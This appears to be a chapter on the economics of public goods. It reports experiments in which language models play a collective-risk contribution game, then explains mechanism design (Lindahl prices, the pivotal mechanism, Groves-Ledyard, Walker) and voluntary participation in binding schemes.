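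The prompt might have encouraged these contributions. It labelled the pool a "climate account" and stated that the group must reach the target, but did not specify each player's own goal. Huynh and colleagues therefore tried a neutral version, then added the opening statement that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows average contributions per player.

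| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, neutral | Zero risk, own payoff stated | 10% risk, own payoff stated | 90% risk, own payoff stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

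Neutral wording made little difference at zero risk. Stating the goal sharply reduced contributions from three of the four models that had been contributing, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal and did not test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff. The models may have needed a clear goal of any kind, or they may have followed a hint to be selfish.

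In calls separate from the game, Huynh and colleagues asked the models which plan has the higher average payoff: contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually answered correctly at different levels of risk, yet contributed almost the same amount at each. By contrast, many of the people in Lausanne did not know which choice paid best.

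Groups could reach the target and still play badly. Groups of Grok 4.20 always reached it, usually by round seven, but each player then gave another 13 units on average with no benefit. They lost 80% of what they could have earned. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also reached the target every time but lost only 21%, nearly all by contributing when the risk was too low to justify it. Qwen3-235B gave 2 units in almost every round until the last, when 95% of its players gave nothing. Its groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games, though they would have reached it in all 110 if every player had repeated its previous move in the last round.

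### Whether reasoning makes models less generous

Huynh and colleagues used versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 that do not reason at length before answering. Reasoning might have prevented some of the models' mistakes, but it may also make models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models from several companies in public goods games and other games of cooperation and punishment, and found that reasoning models cooperated less than non-reasoning ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) also found that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games.

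Li and Shirado tested models such as OpenAI's o1, which newer ones have since replaced, so the difference may no longer be the same size. Their title comes from a paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who argued that people give on impulse and become greedier when they stop to think. That claim is disputed too, as Capraro and Cococcioni found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish.

In a one-shot linear game, a model that has become greedier and one that has become better at following its incentives both contribute nothing. The collective-risk game can distinguish them, because at high risk a self-interested player who expects the others to contribute their share should contribute its own. Reasoning that improved a model's response to incentives would lower its contributions at low risk but not at high risk. Huynh and colleagues did not compare reasoning and non-reasoning versions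 of the same model, so their results don't show whether reasoning makes a model greedier or better at following its incentives.

Other recent tests suggest that models respond weakly to payoffs. Huynh and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which contributions to a public good could stay the same even when the good returned nothing. Pham and colleagues (2026) had models play games about racing to develop AI, and found that models could recall the rules correctly but still calculate expected payoffs poorly.

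### Copies of one model and other partners

When all six players are copies of one model, an agent that adjusts to its partners and an agent that always gives 2 units may contribute the same amounts. To tell them apart, Huynh and colleagues ran 1,000 games in which one model played with five scripted partners, without telling it about the scripts. In some games all the partners gave nothing, and in others they all gave 4 units every round. Contributing is a waste in both cases, because the target is out of reach in the first and certain to be met in the second.

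At first, a model has no record of how its partners play, so it may reasonably contribute in the early rounds. After six or seven rounds, however, the record shows that nothing the model does can change the outcome. The table gives average contributions before and after that point.

| Model | Before: partners give 0 | Before: partners give 4 | After: partners give 0 | After: partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
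| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three of the models almost stopped contributing once the outcome was settled, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 continued. Some of these later contributions may be due to poor arithmetic, because the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up. Qwen3-235B gave more to partners who gave nothing than to partners who gave 4, which is the opposite of conditional cooperation.

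In the remaining scripted games, the partners gave 2 units every round or copied the group's average, which also came to 2. Giving nothing is then best when the risk is below 50%, and giving 20 is best when the risk is above 50%. Across all 1,000 games, the models played the best response in only 186, and in all of those it was the equal share that most models gave anyway. The models other than Grok 4.20 responded to their partners, whose behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what each model gave. Risk explained at most 5%, but it would have explained half for a player who always chose the best response.

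Huynh and colleagues also mixed two models in the same group, in 1,500 games. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six players, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because the other five gave exactly their equal share and could not make up for a player who stopped contributing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 gave more than they needed to, so they could make up the shortfall. One Grok 4.20 player was enough for five Qwen3-235B players to succeed in most games. Most models took advantage of Grok 4.20's high contributions. With five Grok 4.20 partners, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about half its equal share.

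A model's success or failure among copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will do with other partners. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) similarly found that repeating a game is less effective at sustaining cooperation among models when the players differ. Games among copies can still show whether a model responds to the stakes. The contributions at zero risk are clear evidence that most of these models did not, because contributing at zero risk loses money whatever the partners do.

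### Which models would spread

People who run AI agents might keep the ones that earn the most and replace the rest. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to simulate a population in which agents sometimes switch to another agent's model, and are more likely to do so if that agent earned more.

Within a group, whoever contributes less earns more, whether or not the group reaches the target, unless missing it means certain loss. In a population of only six agents, who all play together, imitation therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which gave less than its partners. When missing the target carried a 90% risk of loss, populations selected this way reached it in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random.

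In a population of 30 agents playing in random groups of six, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when the risk was 50% or 90%. Agents could now earn less than members of other groups. For example, at a risk of 90%, an agent that gives 18 units to a group that falls short keeps 2.2 on average, while an agent that gives 20 to a successful group keeps 20. As in the optional games of Hauert and colleagues, cooperators can earn less than the free-riders in their own group and still do better on average across the population. The advantage appeared with as few as seven or eight agents. But at a risk of 10%, Qwen3-235B prevailed in the larger population too, and the results for both population sizes changed when selection was weak or when one of the models was left out.

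Cooperation can still break down in a larger population. Willis and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for a simpler collective-risk game. Imitation of the highest earners drove larger groups towards selfish strategies that left everyone worse off. Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) let the prompts evolve. The prompts came to favour defection when individual agents competed, but remained cooperative when whole groups did.

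## Taxes and prices that make honest reporting worthwhile

A planner can ask people how much they value a public good, then use the answers to decide whether to provide it and how much each person should pay, instead of letting people choose their own contributions. Economists call a set of rules that turns reports or choices into an outcome and payments a mechanism. The hard part is finding a mechanism that gives self-interested people a reason to answer honestly.

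### Why people misreport what a good is worth

Suppose three neighbours are considering a playground that costs 90. It is worth 55 to Carla, 35 to Dan and 10 to Eve. Their values total 100, so building it is efficient, but the planner doesn't know them and has to ask.

As with the street lamps, people have a reason to understate their values if the planner charges them in proportion to their answers. Carla would pay 49.5 if all three were honest. If she said 46 instead, the reported total would be 91, the playground would still be built, and she would pay about 45.5.

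Splitting the cost equally, whatever people say, creates the opposite problem, because people can exaggerate without changing their share. If everyone pays 30, Carla gains 25 from the playground and might as well say that it is worth a million to her, while Eve loses 20 and might as well claim a million in harm.

Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that people who value a public good more should pay a higher share of its cost. Under Lindahl prices, each person pays her own price per unit. The prices add up to the cost of a unit, and they are set so that everyone wants the same amount. At that amount, another unit is worth exactly its price to each person, so these values also add up to the cost of a unit, as Samuelson's condition requires.

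Ann and Bea from the second section have a payoff of x + b ln y, with b = 2 for Ann and b = 3 for Bea. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) also uses these preferences as an example. A person with this payoff who faces a price of p per unit wants b / p units. If Ann pays 0.4 per unit and Bea pays 0.6, both want 5 units, which is the efficient amount. Ann pays 2 tokens in total and Bea pays 3.

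But to set these prices, the planner has to ask Ann and Bea for their values of b. Ann starts with 10 tokens and gets a payoff of about 11.2 if both are honest. If she reports that b is zero, the planner charges her nothing and buys 3 units at Bea's expense, and Ann's payoff rises to 12.2, the same as without a planner. In this example, a person's total payment equals the b she reports, so a report works exactly like a voluntary contribution.

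Buyers of ordinary goods can also gain by hiding how much they want something, but in a large market one buyer hardly affects the price. With Lindahl prices, each person is the only buyer at her own price, so adding people does not reduce her influence over it.

### The pivotal mechanism

The pivotal mechanism removes the gain from lying by making a person's payment independent of her own report, unless her report changes the decision. It belongs to the family of VCG mechanisms, which *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) credits to independent work by William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

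The planner first assigns each neighbour an equal share of the cost, 30. Each then reports a net value, which is what the playground is worth to her minus her share. The planner builds it if the reported net values add up to more than zero. The planner then works out what the decision would have been without each person's report. Anyone whose report changed the decision is pivotal, and pays a tax equal to the net loss the change imposes on the others.

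| | Carla | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| Net value after paying 30 | 25 | 5 | −20 |
| Total net value to the other two | −15 | 5 | 30 |
| Decision without this person | Don't build | Build | Build |
| Tax | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Final gain or loss | 10 | 5 | −20 |

The net values add up to 10, so the planner builds the playground. Without Carla, the planner would have rejected it, because Dan and Eve's net values add up to −15. Carla therefore pays a tax of 15 on top of her 30. Dan and Eve pay no tax because the planner would have built the playground without either one of them.

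Carla cannot lower her tax of 15 by understating her value, because the amount depends only on Dan's and Eve's reports. Any report above 15 gives her the same result as reporting truthfully. If she reported less than 15, she would avoid the tax but lose the playground, and end up with nothing instead of 10. Eve could block the playground only by reporting a net value below −30. She would then be pivotal and pay a tax of 30, which is worse than losing 20.

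The same reasoning works for any reports. Let v be a person's true net value and S the total that the others report. If S is negative, the project goes ahead only if her report changes the decision, and she then gets v + S after tax, compared with 0 if it doesn't go ahead. If S is positive, she gets v if the project goes ahead and pays a tax of S if her report blocks it. In both cases, she is better off with the project than without it by v + S, so she prefers it when v + S is positive and prefers to block it when v + S is negative. If she reports honestly, the planner makes the choice she prefers. Honesty is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than lying, whatever the others report, and is sometimes better.

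Unlike a majority vote, the pivotal mechanism takes account of how much people care. If Eve's net loss were 40 instead of 20, Carla and Dan would still outvote her, and the three would lose 10 in total. Under the pivotal mechanism, Eve would block the playground and pay a tax of 30. In *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves "Pivotal Mechanism" as an Alternative to Voting for Organizational Control*, Listokin considers the mechanism for this reason as a way for organisations to make decisions when their stakeholders' interests conflict.

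### Where the tax goes

In the original example, the neighbours' final gains and losses add up to −5. The playground produces a net gain of 10, but Carla's tax takes 15 out of the group. If nobody in the group benefits from that money, the three would have been better off in total without the playground, even though building it was the efficient decision.

Returning the tax revenue to the neighbours would give them a new reason to lie. Suppose the planner returns a third of it to each neighbour, which is 5 each if all are honest. If Dan reports a net value of −4 instead of 5, the total is still positive, so the planner still builds the playground. But Carla's tax rises to 24, and Dan gets back 8. Giving the money to Eve as compensation would fail too, because she could increase the payment by exaggerating her loss.

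In the late 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that no refund scheme solves the problem completely. If a mechanism always makes the efficient decision and honesty is always a dominant choice, then for some combinations of values the payments cannot add up to zero. Their theorem assumes that people might place any value on the project, and that a person's payoff is this value plus money, so her wealth does not change what the project is worth to her.

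They first showed that any such mechanism must use a payment rule of the kind Groves described. When the project goes ahead, each person receives the total net value that the others report, or pays it if it is negative. She may also receive or pay a further amount that depends only on the others' reports. The pivotal mechanism is one example.

With two people, the rest of the proof is short. Let their net values be a and b, and let the further amounts they receive be f(b) and g(a). If the project goes ahead, the planner pays out a + b + f(b) + g(a) in total. Otherwise, the planner pays out f(b) + g(a). Now suppose that each net value may be 10 or −10. Unless both are 10, either a + b is zero or the project does not go ahead, so a balanced budget requires

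f(−10) + g(10) = 0, f(10) + g(−10) = 0 and f(−10) + g(−10) = 0

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives f(10) + g(10) = 0. But when both net values are 10, the planner must pay out 20 and collects nothing.

Relaxing the theorem's assumptions can restore a balanced budget. Healy notes an exception when everyone's benefit from the good follows a quadratic curve with the same slope. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that an efficient mechanism can also balance its budget if honesty only has to be each person's best choice on average when they expect the others to be honest. The imbalance may matter little in a large group, since one person's report rarely changes the decision and the taxes are usually small.

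### Collusion

Honest reporting is a dominant strategy for each person acting alone, but two people can gain by lying together. Suppose Dan reports a net value of 25 instead of 5. The playground would then go ahead even without Carla's report, so she pays no tax and saves 15. Dan still gets 5, so Carla could pay him to lie and both would gain.

People who collude can also push through a project that does more harm than good. If Eve would lose 100 from the playground, honest reports would lead the planner to reject it. But if Carla and Dan each report 1,000, neither is pivotal, because the other's report alone outweighs Eve's loss. They get the playground, pay no tax, and leave Eve 100 worse off. Eve could stop them by reporting −3,000, but she would owe a tax of 2,000.

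Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012), in *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, tested whether people take advantage of this by colluding. Participants chose between alternatives that sometimes set two subgroups against each other. Everybody knew everyone else's preferences, and members of one subgroup could collude simply by all doing the same thing. There was still little collusion, except in a treatment that let members of a subgroup communicate. Neighbours, colleagues and shareholders can usually talk to one another, so the risk of collusion outside the laboratory may be closer to the risk in that treatment.

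### When people can refuse

Eve ends up 20 worse off than if there were no playground, so she would refuse to take part if refusing could stop it. The mechanism violates individual rationality, the requirement that each person does at least as well as if the good were not provided. If everyone's values were known, Carla and Dan could pay Eve 20 out of the 30 they gain between them. But when values are private, Eve has a reason to exaggerate her loss, and Carla and Dan have a reason to understate their gains.

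In a large group, this problem can prevent provision almost entirely. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a decision that requires everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows what a yes would be worth to her, and these values are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. They prove that, under very mild conditions, the chance of an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. They also give an example where this happens even though everyone knows a yes would be efficient.

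Payments can fall short of a project's cost even when the project is worth building. Suppose a project is worth either 100 or 10 to each person, with equal probability, and costs 40 per person. In a large group, the average value will be close to 55, so the project is almost certainly worth building. But someone who values it at 10 will agree to pay at most 10. Someone who values it at 100 can claim to value it at 10, so they will pay much more than 10 only if an honest answer makes the project much more likely to go ahead.

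To work out how much more likely, let H be the chance that the project goes ahead if a given person reports 100, and L the chance if she reports 10. The expected payment from someone with the low value can be at most 10L. Someone with the high value must do at least as well by being honest as by reporting 10, so her expected payment can be at most 100(H − L) + 10L. The average of these two amounts must cover the expected cost per person, which is 40 times the average of H and L. This works out to

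H ≥ 2L

A single report of 100 would therefore have to at least double the chance that the project goes ahead. In a large group, one report can have that effect only if the project is limited to the rare cases when about two thirds of the members value it highly. The table shows how often the project is worth its cost, and how often any mechanism could provide it if the members pay for it themselves and nobody expects to lose by taking part.

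| Group size | Project is worth its cost | Highest possible chance of provision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 30 | 98% | 8% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 0.1% |

This is a stronger form of Olson's claim about large groups, since it holds whatever rules the group adopts. But it depends on several assumptions. The cost in this example grows with the group. If the cost stayed fixed, a charge of 10 each would eventually cover it. If people's values were related instead of independent, a planner could check one person's report against the others'. And a government that can make Eve pay does not have to satisfy individual rationality.

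Being able to exclude people would also help. The group could charge 90 for admission, which everyone with the high value would pay. In a large group, this would raise about 45 per member, enough to cover the cost of 40. But it would shut out the half of the group who value the good at 10, which is the waste Samuelson objected to in the case of the uncrowded road.

### Settling for Nash equilibrium

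Saijo and Yamato recount how theorists responded to these difficulties. Leonid Hurwicz had shown in 1972 that people can gain by misreporting their preferences even in markets for private goods, and John Ledyard and John Roberts extended this result to public goods in 1974. Theodore Groves and Ledyard then dropped the requirement that honesty be a dominant choice. In their 1977 mechanism, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, but every Nash equilibrium is efficient.

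Each of n people proposes an addition to the public good, xᵢ, which may be negative. The planner provides the sum of the proposals. Everyone pays an equal share of the cost, plus an adjustment that depends on how far her proposal is from the others':

adjustment for person i = (γ / 2) × [ ((n − 1) / n) × (xᵢ − average of the others' proposals)² − variance of the others' proposals ]

The planner chooses γ, which sets how strongly the mechanism penalises people for departing from the average. The variance term makes the adjustments sum to zero whatever people propose, so the budget always balances. This term does not affect anyone's incentives, because a person cannot change the variance of other people's proposals.

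The squared term makes proposing another unit more expensive for people who propose more than the average of the others, and cheaper for people who propose less. Each person stops adding units when another one is worth exactly what it costs her. The differences between each proposal and the average of the others add up to zero, so these personal costs add up to the full cost of a unit. In equilibrium, everyone's benefits from another unit therefore also add up to its full cost, which is Samuelson's condition.

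*The Groves-Ledyard mechanism* reports an experiment by Chen and Plott (1996) in which five people faced a cost of 5 per unit and the efficient amount was 5 units. At that amount, another unit was worth −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the five participants. When γ is 1 and the total is 5, proposing one more unit costs a person an amount equal to her current proposal, so the equilibrium proposals are also −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. When γ is 100, a small departure from the average creates the same differences in cost, and all five proposals round to 1.

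This mechanism isn't individually rational either. In equilibrium, the participant who loses 1 from each unit loses 5 from the good and has to pay at least another 5 towards it. Chen and Plott gave participants money at the start to cover such losses.

In 1981, Mark Walker published a mechanism that avoids this by producing Lindahl prices. People again propose additions and the planner provides the total, but now they sit in an imaginary circle. Each person's price per unit is an equal share of the unit's cost, plus the proposal of the neighbour on one side, minus the proposal of the neighbour on the other. Nobody can change her own price, so each adjusts her proposal until the total is the amount she wants at that price. Each proposal is added to one neighbour's price and subtracted from the other's, so the prices always add up to the full cost.

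In equilibrium, everyone wants the same amount of the good at her own price, so these are Lindahl prices. Nobody is worse off than she would be without the good, but Ann would still do better if the rules let her stay out and enjoy what Bea bought.

### How often people report honestly

In experiments with the pivotal mechanism, many people don't report honestly. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, found that these failures were "much more expensive than we had expected". Healy says that only 10% of the reports in Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac's experiment were truthful, and that 13 of the 20 participants never reported their true value. When Kawagoe and Mori gave participants a table of payoffs, the share of truthful reports rose to 47%.

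One reason may be that lying often doesn't lower a player's payoff. Carla gets the same result from any report above 15, so she would not learn from experience that 25 is the safest choice. Cason and colleagues tested this by comparing two mechanisms with two players. In the pivotal mechanism, where many lies earn as much as the truth, both players were honest in only half of the pairs. In a version where the planner chose an amount of the good and any lie reduced a player's payoff, 81% were truthful.

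Healy ran a version with five players and a continuous amount of the good. Students at the California Institute of Technology played 50 rounds in the same group, reporting two numbers that described how much they valued different amounts of the good. They reported both numbers truthfully 54% of the time, and 59% of the time in the last ten rounds. But six of the 20 students did so at most twice, and the five members of a group were never all truthful in the same round.

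Most of the lies did little harm. Given the others' reports, many pairs of numbers led to the same amount of the good as the truthful pair, and so to the same payoff. Most untruthful reports were close to one of these pairs, so groups received about the efficient amount in most rounds even though many members had lied.

Voluntary contributions can do better than the pivotal mechanism when the project is a simple yes-or-no choice. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Iba and colleagues, 2022) compared the two when players knew one another's payoffs. Voluntary contributions produced a larger total surplus and did better on Pareto efficiency and individual rationality. The pivotal mechanism is meant for planners who don't know people's values, so a comparison in which the players know them may not show it at its best.

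### Whether players learn the equilibrium

People who use the Groves-Ledyard or Walker mechanism must find an equilibrium without knowing one another's values. They might find one by trial and error if the mechanism corrects their mistakes. Chen and Plott tested whether a larger penalty, set by the parameter γ, helps. They had four groups of five play 25 or 26 paid rounds with γ at 1 and 25 with γ at 100.

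| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants chose their equilibrium proposal | 38% | 80% |
| Groups provided exactly the efficient amount | 28% | 47% |
| Share of the highest possible total payoff | 91.1% | 97.7% |

Participants also chose the best reply to the previous round's proposals 80% of the time with the larger penalty and 40% of the time with the smaller one. Total payoffs were high in both cases, partly because each person's penalty went to the others and so didn't reduce the group's total.

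Healy compared five mechanisms using the same values for the good, with four groups of five students for each mechanism. The efficient amount was 4.8 units.

| Mechanism | Units in equilibrium | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | 1 | Settled near equilibrium, with too little of the good |
| Equal shares of the cost | 6 | Did not reliably settle, with too much of the good |
| Groves-Ledyard, γ = 100 | 4.8 | Settled near equilibrium |
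| Walker | 4.8 | Kept fluctuating |
| VCG | 4.8 | Highest total payoffs |

In 38 of the 50 rounds under the Walker mechanism, students' total payoff was not significantly higher than it would have been without the public good, and in four it was significantly lower. Yet of the three mechanisms designed to provide the efficient amount, the Walker mechanism was the only one whose equilibrium guaranteed that nobody would lose.

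Errors grow because each player tries to correct the total alone. Suppose everyone's proposal is 0.1 above its equilibrium level. The prices don't change, but each player sees that the other four have proposed 0.4 too much in total, and lowers her own proposal to 0.4 below its equilibrium level. In the next round everyone is 1.6 too high, so the error grows fourfold each time. In the Groves-Ledyard mechanism with γ at 100, the penalty keeps players close to the average. If the other four are each 0.1 too high, a player's best reply is at most 0.09 too high, so the errors shrink.

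Healy's students responded to roughly the average of the last five rounds, but the Walker mechanism was still unstable with these values. He cites other mechanisms that can reach Lindahl prices by a stable path, at least when payoffs are simply a value for the good plus money. His ranking of the five mechanisms could also change with different values. The taxes in his VCG mechanism would have wasted less than 1% of the possible total payoff if everyone had been honest, whereas Carla's tax in the playground example was larger than the whole net gain.

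## Joining a binding scheme when outsiders also benefit

The mechanisms in the last section assume that everyone in the group takes part. But a country can decline to join a treaty, and a firm can decline to join a lobby. If the others go ahead, the country still gets cleaner air and the firm still gets the higher tariff. Unlike a player who stays out of an optional game, these outsiders get the whole good without contributing.

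### Two conditions for taking part

Economists model this choice as a two-stage game. Each player first decides whether to join, without knowing what the others will do. The members then see who has joined, and they alone use the mechanism to decide how much of the good to provide and how to share the cost.

Saijo and Yamato consider individual rationality too weak a requirement for a good that outsiders also enjoy. Individual rationality assumes that if one player refuses to join, the whole scheme collapses and nobody gets the good. Their voluntary participation condition assumes that the others carry on, so it requires that each player does at least as well by joining as by staying out while all the others join.

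Ann and Bea from earlier sections now have the smaller budgets that Saijo and Yamato use, 3 tokens for Ann and 4 for Bea. Their payoffs are still x + b ln y, with b = 2 for Ann and b = 3 for Bea. If both join, Lindahl prices again lead them to buy 5 units, for which Ann pays 2 tokens and Bea pays 3. If only one joins, she buys the amount she would want alone.

| | Bea joins | Bea stays out |
|---|---|---|
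| Ann joins | Ann 4.22, Bea 5.83 | Ann 2.39, Bea 6.08 |
| Ann stays out | Ann 5.20, Bea 4.30 | No good at all |

If Bea joins, Ann gets 4.22 by joining and 5.20 by staying out. Staying out saves Ann 2 tokens, and the two units that Bea no longer buys were worth only about 1.02 to Ann. Bea likewise prefers to stay out if Ann joins. Each would join if the other did not, since having none of the good is the worst outcome for both. There are therefore two pure-strategy equilibria, each with a single member. If that member is Bea, she buys 3 units, the same number she would have bought without any mechanism.

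### Saijo and Yamato's impossibility theorems

The same calculation works for any number of players with payoffs of this kind. Let B be the sum of everyone's b. If all join, they buy B units and each pays her own b. A player who stays out saves b tokens, and the amount of the good falls to B − b. Joining is worthwhile only if

b × ln(B / (B − b)) ≥ b, or b ≥ (1 − 1/e) × B ≈ 0.63 × B

A player must therefore account for at least 63% of the group's total b to want to join when everyone else does. Two players cannot both have that large a share, so at least one player always gains by staying out.

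Saijo and Yamato proved this, assuming that every unit of the good costs the same and that each player has more than b tokens. The result holds for every mechanism that produces Lindahl prices for those who join, whichever kind of equilibrium the players reach, so a better way of eliciting honest reports would not help.

A second, weaker theorem covers payoffs of the form α ln x + (1 − α) ln y, where x is private consumption, y is the amount of the public good, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much a player cares about private consumption. With these payoffs, richer players want more of the public good. Whatever the players' incomes, there are some preferences for which at least one player would stay out. With other preferences, full participation can be an equilibrium.

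Larger groups make the problem worse in both cases. With the first kind of payoff, if one identical copy of each player is added, nobody can account for more than half of B, so nobody wants to join if all the others do. With the second kind, the same thing happens once the group contains enough copies of each player. Saijo and Yamato interpret this as support for Olson's claim about large groups. When there are many other members, one player's absence reduces the good by a smaller fraction, but that player still saves by not paying.

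A player might also expect that if she refuses to join, some but not all of the others will refuse too. In a group of ten identical players with the first kind of payoff, she would join only if she thought her refusal would lead at least six of the other nine to refuse. In a group of 100, the threshold is 63 of the other 99.

These calculations assume that everyone else has joined the scheme. With identical players, smaller schemes also lose members. A second member would double the amount of the good, but she would pay b for an increase worth only 0.69b to her. The only stable scheme has one member, who buys b units even if the efficient amount is 100b.

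### Who joins when players cannot coordinate

Identical players have no obvious way to decide who joins, so each may join with some probability. Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, calculated this probability for two rules. Under the first, members provide the amount that is efficient for them and share the cost equally. Under the second, each member chooses how much to give. Joining still matters under the second rule, because a player who stays out commits herself to giving nothing, and the members give more as a result.

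The table shows the chance that each player joins when everyone has 10 tokens and a payoff of x^0.7 × y^0.3.

| Players | Efficient mechanism | Voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% |
| 10 | 19% | 24% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 2.5% |

With three or more players, the efficient mechanism attracts fewer members than voluntary contributions do because it requires them to contribute more. If all three players join, they provide 9 units under the efficient mechanism and 3.75 under voluntary contributions. If only two have joined, the third gains 1.03 by staying out under the efficient mechanism, but only 0.53 under voluntary contributions.

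Higher participation does not necessarily leave players better off. With ten players and these preferences, voluntary contributions produce only 57% as much of the good on average as the efficient mechanism, and expected payoffs are 7% lower. Voluntary contributions give higher expected payoffs only when players care about the good far more than about private consumption. If the payoff is x^0.1 × y^0.9, ten players earn about 13% more under voluntary contributions.

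### All-or-nothing projects

Prospects for cooperation are better when the good comes in only one size, because members can then be pivotal, as in the threshold games. *Voluntary Participation in a Mechanism Implementing a Public Project* (Shinohara, 2007) assumes that members build the project if it is worth more to them than it costs, and that they split the whole cost so that each pays something, but less than the project is worth to her.

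Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 75 to each of three people. If two join, they pay 50 each and gain 25, while the third gains 75. Neither member would leave, because the other would not build it alone. The outsider would not join either, since she already has the project for free. Participation by any two people is therefore an efficient equilibrium.

Shinohara proved that a set of members is a strict equilibrium exactly when the project is worth more to them than it costs, but would not be if any one of them left. Such a set exists whenever the project is worth building, because one can start with everybody and remove unnecessary members until every remaining member is essential. With such a set, no group of players could do better by changing their decisions together. There may also be an equilibrium in which nobody joins. This example has one, because one person's 75 does not cover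 the cost.

The result does not carry over to goods that come in several units. Each of the four neighbours in the first section valued successive street lamps at 40, 30, 20 and 10, and a lamp cost 35. If all four join and split the cost equally, they buy four lamps and each gains 65. If one stays out, the other three still buy three lamps, and the one who stayed out gains 90. Members of smaller schemes also gain by leaving, until only one member is left and the street again has a single lamp. *Contributing or Free-Riding?* (Furusawa and Konishi, 2011) cites later work by Shinohara in which efficient outcomes become harder to support as the efficient amount of the good rises.

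The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson (1997) argue that if bargaining is truly voluntary, people must first be free to decide whether to take part in it. In their model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

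These equilibria can be fragile. Suppose a larger project costs 95 and is worth 10 to each of 30 people. It needs ten members, who each pay 9.5 and gain only 0.5. If attending the negotiations costs 0.6, each of the ten would rather stay away. An eleventh member would reduce each member's share to about 8.6, but then any of the eleven could leave without stopping the project. So nobody joins, although the project is worth 300 to the group.

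The group would also struggle if joining were free but its members couldn't agree on which ten should join. A player who joins gains 0.5 if exactly nine others join but wastes more than 8 if ten others do, so in the equilibrium where everyone joins with the same positive probability, that probability is 2.7%. The project then goes ahead less than once in 100 million attempts.

In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) tested the Dixit-Olson game in the laboratory. Outcomes fell short of efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly in larger groups. Letting players talk beforehand did little to help them settle on an efficient set of members. In contrast, groups that could communicate in experiments by van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes chose which members would contribute.

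### What counts as voluntary

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes two replies that defenders of the Coase theorem have to Dixit and Olson. The first is that the theorem assumes well-defined property rights, which the providers of a non-excludable good lack. The second is that the game has efficient equilibria, and it is unclear why players would fail to coordinate on one of them.

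Ellingsen and Paltseva therefore looked for an example that avoids both objections. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the high-quality cable together, each gains 8.

Now suppose one family refuses to take part, and both know that they will later bargain over access and split its value equally. The other family buys the cheaper cable, because that leaves it with 5, while the better one would leave it with 4. The family that refused pays 10 for access worth 20, gaining 10 instead of the 8 it would get by joining. So there is no equilibrium in which both families join, and the island gets the inferior cable even though its owner could cut the other family off.

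The example depends on what refusing involves. Dixit and Olson let a player ignore all offers for as long as she likes, but she cannot make an offer during that time. Ellingsen and Paltseva find this restriction debatable. In later work, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they conclude that bargaining between two players is efficient in all consistent equilibria, even when participation is voluntary. With more than two players, every consistent equilibrium is still inefficient in some situations.

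### Stable schemes in the linear game

Suppose players in the four-player game from the first section, where m is 0.4, can form a scheme whose members must contribute whatever is best for them jointly. Two members would together get back only 0.8 for each token they contributed, so they would contribute nothing. Three would get back 1.2, so they would contribute everything.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
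|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

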